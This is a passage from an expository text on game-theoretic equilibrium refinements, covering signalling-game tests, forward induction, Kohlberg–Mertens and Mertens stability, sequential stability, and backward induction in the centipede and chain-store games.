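If there is such a group, the equilibrium fails. This removes the threat in the entry game, because if both types enter, the incumbent believes that the entrant is weak with probability 1/2 and accommodates, so both types gain.

In the education model with 1% low-ability workers, the test also removes the least-cost separating equilibrium. If both types chose an education of 0.1, the wage would be 1.99. Low-ability workers would then get 1.89 instead of 1, and high-ability workers 1.94 instead of 1.5. The pooling equilibrium without education fails too, because only high-ability workers would gain from choosing an education of 0.015 if it earned them a wage of 2. No equilibrium passes when fewer than half of workers have low ability.

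Cai and colleagues try to reduce this problem with a local version of the test, in which a group can include only types whose equilibrium signals are next to the unexpected one. With many types, the least-cost separating equilibrium passes if signalling is effective enough and high types aren't too common. But in the two-type example with very few low types, again no equilibrium passes. They take this to mean that the test doesn't rule out pooling in favour of separation, which is true only because the test rules out both.

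Joseph Farrell applied the same idea to cheap talk, where messages don't directly affect payoffs. The intuitive criterion and D1 have no effect there, because the receiver can interpret any unsent message like one the sender already uses, leaving no type with a reason to deviate. Farrell assumed that the sender can always invent a new message, a neologism, whose literal meaning is "my type is in $K$". The neologism is credible if exactly the types in $K$ would gain if the receiver believed it. An equilibrium is neologism-proof if no credible neologism exists.

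This condition can also be too demanding. In one of Farrell's games, the receiver has three possible replies, and the two types of sender get these payoffs.

| Sender | Reply suited to type 1 | Reply suited to type 2 | Reply suited to not knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Type 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

In the only equilibrium outcome, messages reveal nothing, so type 1 gets 0 and type 2 gets 2. The neologism "I am type 1" is credible because, if believed, it would give type 1 a payoff of 2 but type 2 only 1. The equilibrium is therefore not neologism-proof. But once type 1 makes this claim, a sender who doesn't make it must be type 2 and gets 0, so type 2 would prefer to make the claim too and get 1. The Stiglitz critique applies here as well, because the neologism is credible only if the receiver still interprets silence as before.

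### Comparing whole equilibria

Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite (1993), in *Belief-based refinements in signalling games*, avoid this inconsistency by requiring the receiver to interpret a message as part of some complete equilibrium. Suppose that no type sends $m$ in equilibrium A, but a group of types $K$ sends it in equilibrium B, where every type in $K$ does at least as well as in A and at least one does better. The receiver should then take $m$ as an attempt by the types in $K$ to move to B, and form a belief from their prior proportions. If the belief that supports A differs from this one, B defeats A. An equilibrium is undefeated if no other equilibrium defeats it.

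With 1% low-ability workers, a pooling equilibrium with an education of 0.01 defeats the least-cost separating one, because nobody chooses 0.01 in the separating equilibrium and both types would be better off pooling there. The pooling equilibrium without education is undefeated, since any change would leave high-ability workers with less than 1.99. When more than half of workers have low ability, high-ability workers prefer 1.5 to the pooled wage, so the separating equilibrium is the undefeated one. This is much more sensible than selecting separation whatever the share of low-ability workers. Still, the prediction changes abruptly when that share passes one half, where the payoff of low-ability workers drops from 1.5 to 1.

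Undefeated equilibrium has no effect in the beer-quiche game. The beer equilibrium can't defeat the quiche equilibrium because wimps also have beer in the former but prefer the latter. However, *Decision Making Under Information Asymmetry* (Schmidt and Buell, 2014) reports a laboratory experiment in which undefeated equilibrium predicted choices better than the intuitive criterion did.

Zeng's persuasiveness criterion weakens the requirement that every type in the group prefer the new equilibrium. Some types may move first because they prefer it, and others may follow because staying behind would reveal their type. In the beer-quiche game, surly senders prefer the beer equilibrium, and wimps follow because they would otherwise be the only ones choosing quiche. Zeng proves that, in a class of games that includes Spence's model, the criterion selects an equilibrium that is best for the highest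 type.

The table shows which equilibria remain under each test.

| Test | Entry game, second version | Beer-quiche | Education, 1% low ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive criterion | Both types in, or both out | Beer | Least-cost separation |
| D1 | Both types in | Beer | Least-cost separation |
| Perfect sequential equilibrium | Both types in | Beer | None |
| Undefeated equilibrium | Both types in | Beer or quiche | No education |
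| Persuasiveness | Both types in | Beer | No education |

Persuasiveness gives the most plausible answer in all three games, but comparisons between equilibria can form a cycle. Mailath and colleagues showed this with a game that has three equally likely types and four equilibria. The sender's payoffs are as follows.

| Equilibrium | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Types that send the equilibrium's own message |
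|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 and 3 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 and 3 |
| Pooling | 2 | 2 | 2 | None |

Types 1 and 3 would gain by moving from B to A, types 2 and 3 by moving from A to C, and types 1 and 2 by moving from C to B. Each of these equilibria therefore defeats another, and all three defeat the pooling equilibrium, so no equilibrium is undefeated or most persuasive. All four satisfy the intuitive criterion and D1. Zeng suggests that the pooling equilibrium may be the most reasonable prediction, because the receiver has grounds to doubt any interpretation of the other messages. But in each of A, B and C, two types do better than in the pooling equilibrium and the third does no worse.

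## Forward induction and strategic stability

The tests for signalling games check which type could gain from a surprising message. In forward induction, players apply the same reasoning to plans, working out what someone who made a particular move could have been hoping for. In van Damme's words, players should interpret past actions, whenever possible, as part of "a grand plan that is globally optimal".

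### The outside-option game

The standard example comes from Kohlberg and Mertens, with payoffs here from Hillas and Kohlberg. Player 1 can stop, in which case she gets 2 and player 2 gets 5. If she continues, the players choose simultaneously, player 1 between Up and Down and player 2 between Left and Right.

| Player 1's plan | Player 2: Left | Player 2: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 2, 5 | 2, 5 |
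| Continue, then Up | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Continue, then Down | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |

Down and Right form an equilibrium of the subgame that gives player 1 a payoff of 1. If she expects this equilibrium, she stops. The strategies "Stop, but choose Down after continuing" and "Right" therefore form a subgame-perfect equilibrium. It is also sequential and trembling-hand perfect, because every action in it remains optimal when trembles are small.

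Now suppose player 1 continues instead of stopping. According to the equilibrium, player 2 should expect Down. But continuing and then choosing Down would give player 1 at most 1, and she has just turned down a sure 2. Only a plan to choose Up could justify continuing, since Up gives her 4 if player 2 chooses Left. Player 2 should therefore choose Left and get 1 instead of 0. Player 1 can work this out in advance, so she continues. Player 2 would have preferred her to stop, but can't credibly threaten to respond as if she will choose Down.

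Under backward induction, player 2 treats the surprise as a slip, after which player 1 follows her original plan, while under forward induction he treats it as the first half of a different plan. Hillas and Kohlberg describe the two ideas as mirror images, since backward induction assumes that opponents will be rational in the future and forward induction assumes that they were rational in the past. In this game, deleting dominated strategies also gives the forward-induction answer. Stopping is always better for player 1 than continuing and choosing Down, so that plan is deleted. Right is then never better than Left for player 2, and if player 2 chooses Left, player 1 prefers to continue.

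### Redrawing a choice

Subgame perfection can depend on how the modeler draws the tree, as the example with two suppliers showed. Sequential and trembling-hand perfect equilibrium have the same weakness. We can see this in the outside-option game by raising player 1's payoff for Up against Right from 0 to 1.5.

Suppose first that player 1 makes a single choice among stopping, Up and Down, and player 2 learns only whether she stopped. If she doesn't stop and player 2 assigns probability d to Down, Right gives player 2 an expected payoff of 4d and Left gives 1 − d, so Right is optimal when d is at least 1/5. Against Right, player 1 gets 2 from stopping, 1.5 from Up and 1 from Down, so she stops. Stopping and Right therefore form a sequential equilibrium, which is also perfect because equally likely trembles to Up and Down give d = 1/2.

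Now let player 1 choose in two steps, first whether to continue and then between Up and Down. Once she has continued, Up is better than Down whatever player 2 does. Player 2 therefore expects Up and chooses Left, so player 1 continues and gets 4. Stopping is no longer part of any sequential equilibrium, although the players' options, payoffs and information about each other are the same as before.

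Hillas and Kohlberg consider this a defect. Whether a player would keep to a recommended strategy depends on which strategies are best replies to her beliefs, so if two games have the same best replies for every belief, the same behaviour should be self-enforcing in both. It also should not matter whether the modeler lists a mixture of existing strategies as a separate strategy, because a player could already have chosen among them at random. On this view, a solution should satisfy invariance, which means that it depends only on the reduced normal form, the payoff table after removing every strategy that duplicates another or a mixture of others.

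Invariance has surprisingly strong consequences when combined with backward induction. In the game with the original payoffs, we can give player 1 a third action after continuing, called Mix. With probability 3/4 it leads to the payoffs from stopping, and otherwise it has the same effect as Up. Against Left, Mix gives 2.5 to player 1 and 4 to player 2, and against Right it gives 1.5 and 3.75. Adding Mix leaves the reduced normal form unchanged. But in the subgame, Mix is better for player 1 than Down whatever player 2 does. Once Down is eliminated, player 2 does better with Left than with Right against both Up and Mix, and player 1's best reply to Left is Up. The subgame therefore has only one equilibrium, which gives player 1 a payoff of 4, so she continues. Backward induction in the enlarged game gives the same answer as forward induction in the original one.

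One objection is that the games are not equivalent. Mix gives player 1 some chance of getting back the option she has just rejected, which the original tree does not allow. The number of steps also matters if people make mistakes. A player who continues by mistake in the two-step tree can still think before choosing between Up and Down, while in the one-step tree the mistake itself determines which of the two she plays. Hillas and Kohlberg answer that a modeler who considers mistakes possible should write them into the game with their probabilities. They also limit their claim to which behaviour is self-enforcing, and accept that actual behaviour may depend on how a game is presented. Their position is consistent, but it makes invariance only as convincing as the assumption that players never make mistakes in the game as written.

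### Why the solution has to be a set

Kohlberg and Mertens wanted a concept that gives an answer in every game and satisfies four further requirements:

- Admissibility: players don't use weakly dominated strategies.
- Backward induction: the solution includes a sequential equilibrium of the tree.
- Invariance: the solution depends only on the reduced normal form.
- Iterated dominance: the solution survives the deletion of a dominated strategy.

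No concept that selects a single equilibrium can satisfy them all. Hillas and Kohlberg illustrate one conflict with this game, in which both players move simultaneously.

| Player 1 | Player 2: Left | Player 2: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Middle | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Top is always best for player 1. If we delete Bottom, Left weakly dominates Right, so admissibility requires player 2 to choose Left. If we delete Middle instead, admissibility requires Right, so no single equilibrium survives both deletions.

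Backward induction and invariance conflict as well. Suppose player 1 can stop and take 1 from player 2. If she continues, they play a matching game for a stake of 2. Player 1 wins if they play Up and Left or Down and Right, and player 2 wins otherwise. The matching game is worth 0 on average, so player 1 stops, and player 2 plans to choose Left with probability 1/2.

Now add a redundant action after continuing, which has the effect of stopping with probability α and of Up otherwise. If player 2 chooses Left with probability q, this action gives player 1 α + (1 − α)(4q − 2), and Down gives her 2 − 4q. In the equilibrium of the enlarged subgame, these must be equal, so

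$$q=\frac{4-3\alpha}{8-4\alpha}.$$

For α = 1/2, q is 5/12, and as α rises from 0 to 1, q falls from 1/2 to 1/4. Each tree has exactly one sequential equilibrium, which differs from tree to tree, but all the trees have the same reduced normal form. A solution that satisfies both requirements must therefore contain all these equilibria.

They have the same outcome, however, since player 1 always stops. Hillas and Kohlberg suggest that a set of equilibria can represent a single pattern of behaviour in which one player's expectations are deliberately left vague. Player 1 needs to know only that q is between 1/4 and 3/4 to know that she should stop. Hillas and Kohlberg admit that they can't turn this interpretation into a general theory, particularly for games with more than two players, where a third player's best choice may depend on the exact plan that is left vague.

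### Stable sets

Kohlberg and Mertens defined stability by perturbing players' complete plans. Give each player $n$ a small number $\delta_n>0$ and a mixed strategy $\eta_n$ that uses every plan. A player who intends to follow plan $s_n$ then actually plays

$$(1-\delta_n)\,s_n+\delta_n\,\eta_n .$$

A closed set of equilibria is stable if every game perturbed in this way has an equilibrium close to the set when the $\delta_n$ are small enough. The set of all equilibria has this property, so Kohlberg and Mertens also required a stable set to be minimal, meaning that no smaller closed set inside it has the property.

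Trembling-hand perfection requires only that some sequence of small mistakes support the equilibrium, while stability requires a nearby equilibrium for all small mistakes. In the outside-option game, suppose player 1 chooses "continue, then Up" by mistake ten times as often as "continue, then Down". When she continues, player 2 assigns Down a probability of at most 1/11, since she would never choose "continue, then Down" on purpose. This is below 1/5, so player 2 chooses Left, and player 1 no longer wants to stop. Stopping is therefore not the outcome of any stable set.

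The threat in the second version of the entry game fails for a similar reason. Suppose strong and weak firms enter by mistake equally often. The incumbent then fights only if some weak firms also enter on purpose. But whenever a weak firm is willing to enter, a strong firm strictly gains from entering, so no equilibrium exists near "both types stay out". The equilibrium in which both types enter is stable even as a single point, because everyone strictly prefers their action to the alternative and small mistakes don't change that.

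This argument also explains why stability implies the signalling tests. Take an equilibrium outcome in which nobody sends message m, and suppose that D1 excludes type θ after m. Then in every equilibrium with this outcome, θ would lose by sending m, because any reply that made θ willing to send it would give another type a strict gain. Now choose mistakes in which θ sends m far less often than the other types. In an equilibrium close to the original ones, θ still loses by sending m and so sends it only by mistake. The receiver therefore assigns almost zero probability to θ after m. A stable outcome must survive with that belief, as D1 requires. The intuitive criterion follows in the same way.

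The argument assumes that all equilibria in the set have the same outcome, since otherwise θ's equilibrium payoff would not be a fixed benchmark. The result therefore needs generic payoffs. Kohlberg and Mertens proved that, for almost all payoffs in a given tree, equilibria in the same connected piece have the same outcome, and some stable set lies within a single piece.

### From the 1986 definition to Mertens's

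Kohlberg and Mertens knew that their definition had faults. Hillas and Kohlberg report an example by Faruk Gul in which a stable set has a different outcome from the game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium. Stable sets can also consist of disconnected pieces. Govindan and Wilson (2006) show this in *Sufficient conditions for stable equilibria*, using a game in which two players take turns and each can end the game on their turn.

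| Player 1's plan | Player 2: stop at once | Player 2: go on, then stop | Player 2: always go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Go on, then stop | 0, 2 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Always go on | 0, 2 | 0, 4 | 0, 0 |

Player 1 stops at once in every equilibrium, which is optimal only if player 2 plans to stop at once with probability at least 2/3. Suppose player 1 sometimes goes on by mistake. If she then usually means to stop at her next turn, player 2 does best to stop at once. If she usually means to keep going, player 2 is tempted to go on, and in the nearby equilibrium player 2 stops at once with probability exactly 2/3. Every perturbed game has an equilibrium near one of these two, so the minimal stable set contains only the endpoints, 2/3 and 1. Yet Govindan and Wilson show that, for any probability between 2/3 and 1, adding redundant mixtures to the tree, as in the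 matching game, can make the only sequential equilibrium one in which player 2 stops at once with that probability.

One possible repair is to require sets to survive more kinds of perturbation. Kohlberg and Mertens defined hyperstable sets, which survive all small changes in payoffs, and fully stable sets, which survive a wider range of restrictions on strategies than stable sets do. Fully stable sets always contain a proper equilibrium and so satisfy backward induction. But both hyperstable and fully stable sets can include weakly dominated strategies. None of the three definitions, including that of stable sets, guarantees both admissibility and backward induction.

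Mertens solved this in a series of papers from 1989 onwards. He still perturbed players' complete plans, but he added requirements. Both definitions can be described using a graph that shows the equilibria of each perturbed game above the perturbation that produced it. The 1986 definition requires the part of the graph near the stable set to cover every small perturbation. Mertens also required this part to be connected, and required that no continuous deformation with a fixed boundary could leave a perturbation uncovered. Roughly, if some equilibria count as +1 and others as −1, the equilibria in that part of the graph must add up to the same nonzero total for almost every perturbed game.

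Mertens-stable sets exist in every finite game and satisfy all of Kohlberg and Mertens's requirements. In the alternating game, the stable set is the whole segment from 2/3 to 1. But the exact definition uses homology theory, a branch of algebraic topology, and few economists can check it in an application.

### A stronger kind of forward induction

Stability doesn't capture every notion of forward induction. Van Damme proposed in 1989 that if a player can either stop or play a subgame, and only one equilibrium of the subgame gives her more than stopping, continuing should signal that equilibrium. His example has the following payoffs.

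| Player 1's plan | Player 2: Left | Player 2: Centre | Player 2: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Continue, then Up | 3, 3 | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |
| Continue, then Down | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |

The subgame has three equilibria. In one, the players choose Up and Left, and player 1 gets 3. In the other two, both players randomize, and she gets 1.5. By van Damme's principle, she should continue and player 2 should choose Left. But stopping is also a stable outcome. For example, player 2 might plan to choose Left with probability 1/3 and Centre with probability 2/3. Then player 1 gets 2 from stopping, 2 from continuing with Down and 1 from continuing with Up.

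Hillas and Kohlberg defend this outcome. Given player 2's plan, if player 1 continues, she is more likely to have chosen Down than Up, so player 2 has no reason to be convinced that she chose Up. In the outside-option game, Down could never have yielded as much as stopping, but here it could. Van Damme's principle also assumes that players who reach the subgame will coordinate on one of its equilibria. That assumption may well be plausible, but it goes beyond asking which plans could have been rational.

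### Deriving stability from axioms

Perturbations are a technical device, and it isn't obvious why a rational player should care whether an equilibrium survives all of them. Srihari Govindan and Robert Wilson therefore tried to derive stability from principles about rational decisions.

Their 2006 theorem shows that any set satisfying two assumptions, invariance and strong backward induction, is stable in the 1986 sense, apart from minimality. Strong backward induction concerns perturbations of actions in the game tree. It requires the selected set to contain, for every sequence of vanishing trembles, a quasi-perfect equilibrium that those trembles support. The theorem holds for any number of players, but strong backward induction already requires robustness to every sequence of trembles, so it is close to assuming what was to be explained.

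*On Forward Induction* (Govindan and Wilson, 2009) defines forward induction using weakly sequential equilibria, which are like sequential equilibria except that a player's strategy needn't be optimal at information sets that the strategy itself rules out. A strategy is relevant for an outcome if, in some weakly sequential equilibrium with that outcome, it is optimal at every information set that it doesn't rule out. The outcome satisfies forward induction if it can be supported by beliefs that, at every information set relevant strategies can reach, give positive probability only to relevant strategies.

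In the outside-option game, "continue, then Up" is relevant for the outcome in which player 1 stops, because player 2 might choose Left with probability 1/2, making this plan worth 2, as much as stopping. "Continue, then Down" isn't relevant, so player 2 must expect Up if player 1 continues, and the outcome fails forward induction.

Govindan and Wilson's 2009 paper also shows that the trick with the Mix action works generally in two-player games with generic payoffs. In these games, an outcome satisfies forward induction if every game with the same reduced normal form has a sequential equilibrium with an equivalent outcome. Hillas and Kohlberg had noticed this pattern in every example they examined. The definition of forward induction still allows a player to consider a dominated strategy more likely than a strategy that dominates it. Zheng (2017) points out this gap in *Strong Forward Induction*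 and tries to close it.

Govindan and Wilson (2025), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, drop the assumption about every sequence of trembles. They consider concepts that select closed, connected sets of equilibria, and impose three axioms:

1. Each selected set contains a quasi-perfect equilibrium of the tree.
2. Adding irrelevant dominated strategies doesn't change the selected sets.
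3. Adding irrelevant players doesn't change them either.

An added strategy is irrelevant only if it creates no new equilibria and each belief that the other players could hold in the larger game corresponds to a belief in the original game under which their strategies rank in the same order. Added players must meet a similar condition. In the earlier game with Top, Middle and Bottom, neither Middle nor Bottom is irrelevant, even though player 1 would never use either, because adding Middle gives player 2 a reason to prefer Left and adding Bottom gives player 2 a reason to prefer Right.

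Govindan and Wilson prove that Mertens's stable sets satisfy the axioms. For generic payoffs and any finite number of players, if another solution concept satisfies the axioms, every set it selects contains a stable set, so the set's outcome is stable.

The beer-quiche game shows how axioms that don't mention perturbing plans can have this effect. The quiche equilibrium survives backward induction because nothing in the original game restricts how often wimps order beer by mistake compared with surly senders. Govindan and Wilson add two outsiders who play their own game, in which the first outsider normally opts out. She does so only because the second would randomize, and the second would do that only if one of the first outsider's unused actions is exactly twice as likely as the other. The more likely action makes a surly sender have beer, and the less likely one makes a wimp have it. Govindan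 and Wilson also give wimps a dominated strategy that the second outsider can't distinguish from the less likely action. In every sequential equilibrium of this larger game, the receiver must think that a beer drinker is more likely to be surly, so the quiche equilibrium fails.

These results give a reason to prefer stable outcomes only to someone who accepts a strong form of invariance, one that holds even when outsiders who can override a player's choice are added to the game. They don't make stable sets easier to find. Govindan and Wilson call verifying stability in applications "a forbidding task" and recommend first eliminating candidates with simpler tests such as iterated dominance and forward induction.

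### Stability for outcomes instead of sets

Dilmé (2024), in *Sequentially Stable Outcomes*, gives up some of Kohlberg and Mertens's requirements to get a concept that selects outcomes and works directly on the tree. It perturbs actions at each information set and also allows tiny changes in payoffs. Let $\xi^k$ be a sequence of vanishing trembles. An outcome ω is sequentially stable if, for every such sequence, there are payoffs $u^k$ and strategy profiles $\sigma^k$ such that

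$$\sigma^k\text{ is a Nash equilibrium of }\Gamma(\xi^k,u^k),\qquad u^k\to u,\qquad \text{outcome of }\sigma^k\to\omega .$$

Requiring only that this hold for at least one such sequence would give the sequential equilibrium outcomes, so every sequentially stable outcome is a sequential equilibrium outcome.

Dilmé proves that every finite game has a sequentially stable outcome. Dilmé first changes the payoffs slightly to make them generic, treats each information set as a separate player, and uses the fact that such a game has a stable set with a single outcome. As the payoff changes shrink to zero, these outcomes have a limit, and the limit is sequentially stable because the definition allows for small payoff changes. The result covers the many economic models whose payoffs aren't generic, for example because messages don't directly affect payoffs or because players discount the future at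 a constant rate.

In signalling games, sequentially stable outcomes pass the intuitive criterion and D1, and for generic payoffs they coincide with the outcomes of stable sets. The threat in the entry game also fails under sequential stability. When both types enter by mistake equally often, the incumbent loses by fighting, and a vanishing change in payoffs can't make up for that loss.

But sequential stability can change when two consecutive choices by the same player are merged into one. In the outside-option game, if player 1 makes a single choice among stopping, Up and Down, stopping is not sequentially stable, because her mistakes may lead to Up much more often than to Down. Stopping is sequentially stable if she first decides whether to continue and then chooses between Up and Down, because after continuing by mistake she can still choose Down, which is her best reply to Right however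 the trembles are chosen. The forward-induction argument assumed that continuing must have been part of a plan, but when each action trembles separately, player 1 can continue by mistake without having planned what to do next.

Allowing payoffs to change also means that every Nash equilibrium outcome passes when all players move simultaneously. This includes outcomes of equilibria that use weakly dominated strategies, because a vanishing payoff change can compensate for vanishing mistakes.

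### Excluding implausible actions without trembles

Showing that an outcome isn't sequentially stable requires finding a suitable sequence of trembles. In *Fully Self-Justifiable Outcomes*, Dilmé (2025) offers a test that uses only sequential equilibria, building on a procedure that Andrew McLennan proposed in 1985. In McLennan's opening example, player 1 can stop, with payoffs (2, 0), or choose Middle or Bottom. If player 1 doesn't stop, player 2 chooses without knowing whether player 1 chose Middle or Bottom.

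| Player 1 | Player 2: Left | Player 2: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Stopping is the outcome of some sequential equilibria, but only if player 2 would believe that Middle had a probability of at least 3/4. McLennan calls Middle useless because it isn't optimal for player 1 in any sequential equilibrium. Player 2 must then assign probability zero to paths through the tree with more useless actions than the alternatives. Player 2 therefore believes that player 1 chose Bottom and responds with Right, which gives player 1 a payoff of 3. The procedure repeats with the remaining sequential equilibria until it excludes nothing more.

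This does little in most signalling games, because an action that is foolish in one equilibrium may be sensible in another. In the second version of the entry game, it does not exclude entry by either type, since both enter in the good equilibrium. Dilmé instead considers only sequential equilibria with the outcome being examined. In every equilibrium in which both types stay out, a weak firm would lose by entering, while a strong firm would break even if the incumbent fought with probability exactly 1/2. We therefore exclude entry by the weak type but not by the strong one. The incumbent must then believe that an entrant is strong, and accommodates, so no equilibrium with this outcome remains.

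An outcome is fully self-justifiable if it survives the exclusion of implausible actions in any order. This procedure uses no perturbations beyond those in the definition of sequential equilibrium. Dilmé proves that every sequentially stable outcome is fully self-justifiable, so every finite game has at least one fully self-justifiable outcome. In signalling games, these outcomes pass all of Cho and Kreps's tests and Banks and Sobel's. Full self-justifiability is therefore a convenient test for rejecting outcomes, but passing it doesn't prove that an outcome is sequentially stable.

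### Several senders

Forward induction can be too permissive when several people know the same thing. Vida, Honryo and Āzacis (2026), in *Simple forward induction in monotonic multi-sender signaling games*, imagine twins who always share a mood. They wear red hoodies when it is good and blue ones when it is bad. One day their mother sees one twin in green and the other in blue. Ordinary forward induction allows her to conclude that their mood is good and that both have departed from their habit. It is more natural to conclude that the twin in blue is behaving as usual, so their mood is bad.

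Simple forward induction requires the second inference. If the receiver can tell which sender deviated, and that one deviation is enough to explain what she sees, she must assume that the others did not deviate. Of the types that remain possible, she may believe only in those for which the deviation could have been a best reply, if there are any. This is similar to the question of whether firm C should keep trusting firm A after firm B fails to invest, and the answer is the same as under the definitions of PBE that treat deviations as independent.

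The concept restricts beliefs directly, without perturbing the game. Vida and colleagues prove that in finite multi-sender signalling games with generic payoffs, every outcome that is stable under perturbed strategies satisfies the concept, so at least one such outcome exists. They also study games with a continuum of signals in which all senders know the same type and payoffs satisfy monotonicity conditions like those of Cho and Sobel. In these games, exactly one pure-strategy outcome satisfies the concept. It is fully separating, and the senders choose the same signals as they would if the receiver already knew their type. It is also a limit of stable outcomes of finite games.

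Suppose that two incumbent firms know the costs of production in their industry, and a potential entrant tries to infer these costs from their prices. If one firm changes its price to mislead the entrant, the entrant can still infer the costs from the other firm's price. Neither firm gains by distorting its price, so neither has to give up profit to signal the costs credibly. In the education model, by contrast, able workers had to pay for schooling to distinguish themselves.

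The result depends on the senders having exactly the same information, since otherwise one sender's signal wouldn't reveal what another knows. Vida and colleagues extend the definition of simple forward induction to any game tree, but it is an open question whether every game has an outcome that satisfies it.

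## Does rationality require sequential rationality?

A surprising move can be evidence about a player's type or plan. It can also be evidence that the player isn't rational, or that her payoffs differ from those in the model. Sequential rationality leaves little room for these last two possibilities, because each player must expect the others to follow their strategies from any point on, whatever they have done so far. The argument that rational players should have such expectations rests on four premises:

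1. Players are rational, so they choose what is best for them given their beliefs.
2. They believe this of each other, believe that the others believe it, and so on.
3. They continue to believe it after any move, however surprising.
4. A player who has departed from her strategy once is no more likely to do so again.

In the entry game with a known strong entrant, the first two premises are enough, because the incumbent moves last. The other two matter when a player must predict the next move of an opponent who has just surprised him.

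The second premise can fail even without a surprise. In *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, Rosenthal (1981) describes a choice between taking x dollars for certain and letting a stranger decide what you both get. The stranger can give you $1 million and himself $1, or leave both of you with nothing. If you were certain the stranger was rational, you would turn down any x below $1 million. Most people Rosenthal asked would have accepted less than $1 million.

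### The centipede game

Rosenthal's paper also introduced what became known as the centipede game. Two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or continue. A short version, with payoffs from Aumann's *On the Centipede Game* (1998), has four moves.

| Move | Who moves | Payoffs if the game stops here (Ann, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 2, 1 |
| 2 | Bob | 1, 4 |
| 3 | Ann | 4, 3 |
| 4 | Bob | 3, 6 |
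| After move 4 | Nobody | 6, 5 |

At move 4, Bob gets 6 by stopping and 5 by continuing, so he stops. Ann therefore stops at move 3, where she gets 4 instead of 3. By the same reasoning, Bob stops at move 2 and Ann stops at move 1. Ann gets 2 and Bob gets 1, although both would do much better if they kept going.

Now suppose that Ann continues at move 1. Backward induction tells Bob to stop because Ann would stop at move 3. But the same reasoning told him that Ann would stop at move 1, and she didn't. If he thinks she will continue again with probability q, then continuing and stopping at move 4 gives him

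$$3(1-q)+6q=3+3q,$$

which is more than 4 if q is above 1/3. If Ann thinks that Bob will reason this way with probability r, continuing at move 1 and stopping at move 3 gives her 1 + 3r, which is more than 2 if r is above 1/3. So Ann could have a good reason to continue, provided that Bob might take her move as a sign that she doesn't follow backward induction.

Small doubts that exist from the start can have the same effect. Rosenthal supposes that a player makes the better of two choices with probability 0.5 + 0.4D, up to a maximum of 1, where D is the difference between their expected payoffs. In the four-move game, Bob then continues at move 4 with probability 0.1. This raises Ann's expected payoff from continuing at move 3 to 3.3, so she continues with probability 0.22. Bob therefore continues at move 2 with probability 0.364. At move 1, Ann expects 0.636 × 1 + 0.364 × 4 = 2.09 from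 continuing, so continuing is now the better choice. Rosenthal claims only that doubts can compound in this way if players are less likely to make mistakes that would lose them more, not that people follow this exact rule.

### The chain-store paradox

Reinhard Selten's 1978 chain-store game raises the same problem in a market like the one in the entry game. A chain store has branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a different firm decides whether to enter, having seen what happened in the earlier towns. If it enters, the store either accommodates or fights. The store's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs in all 20 towns. The payoffs in each town are as follows.

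| What happens in the town | Entrant | Chain store |
|---|---|---|
| The firm stays out | 1 | 5 |
| It enters and the store accommodates | 2 | 2 |
| It enters and the store fights | 0 | 0 |

In the last town, the store has no later entrant to deter, so it accommodates. Fighting in the nineteenth town can't change this, so the store accommodates there too, and so on back to the first. Every firm enters, and the store gets 40 in total. A store that kept out the last nine entrants by fighting the first eleven would get 45.

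Suppose the store has fought ten entrants in a row. Sequential rationality requires the eleventh firm to be as sure as the first that the store will accommodate. Selten's own theory of trembles supports this only by treating the ten fights as unrelated mistakes. Most people in the eleventh firm's position would expect another fight, so the fourth premise is much harder to accept here than in a game where each player moves once.

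### Aumann's theorem

*Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (Aumann, 1995) proves that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in games of perfect information, where every player sees all earlier moves. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) states the theorem for finite games with no relevant ties, which means roughly that no player is ever indifferent between outcomes she can choose between.

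In Aumann's model, each possible state of the world specifies a complete strategy for every player. A player knows something if it is true in every state he can't rule out, so he never knows anything false. A player is rational at a node if he doesn't know of another strategy that would give him more from that node on. Aumann requires this at every node, including nodes the player knows the game won't reach, and calls the requirement substantive rationality.

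In the centipede game, the proof works backwards. Bob's strategy must be to stop at move 4, because continuing there gives him less. Ann knows this, so her strategy must be to stop at move 3. Bob knows that Ann knows it, so he must stop at move 2, and Ann must likewise stop at move 1.

The theorem depends on requiring rationality at unreached nodes. Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, instead count any plan as rational at a node that the player knows the game won't reach. Every Nash equilibrium of a perfect-information game is then consistent with common knowledge of rationality. In the entry game with a known strong entrant, suppose the incumbent knows that the entrant will stay out. Dekel and Gul's definition allows the incumbent to plan to fight, while Aumann's rules this out because fighting would give the incumbent −1 instead of 1. Dekel and Gul conclude that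 a useful model should allow players to be certain of each other's moves without knowing them, so that surprises remain possible.

Aumann (1998) shows that Ann stops at once in the centipede game even if we don't assume rationality at unreached nodes. It is enough that, at the start, the players have common knowledge that each will choose rationally at every node the game actually reaches. Suppose move 3 were the last move the game could reach under this assumption. Bob would then know at move 2 that Ann was about to stop, which would give him a payoff of 3. He could get 4 by stopping first, so he would do so, and the game would not reach move 3. The same argument rules out moves 2 and 4 as the last move, so Ann stops at move 1.

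This proof avoids the question of what Bob would think if Ann surprised him. It works because each player in the centipede game wants to stop just before the other, and it doesn't extend to all perfect-information games. It also requires judging a choice by what the player knows when he makes it. Aumann gives an example in which Bob continues at move 2 although Ann will stop at move 3. At the start, Bob can't rule out a state in which Ann would continue at move 3 but stops at move 1. When the game reaches move 2, he can rule out that state and should stop.

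### Binmore and Reny

The economist Ken Binmore argued from 1987 that rational players would not necessarily use their backward-induction strategies after someone had deviated, and he came to regard this claim as generally accepted. People still disagreed about whether common knowledge of rationality at the start of the game keeps play on the backward-induction path.

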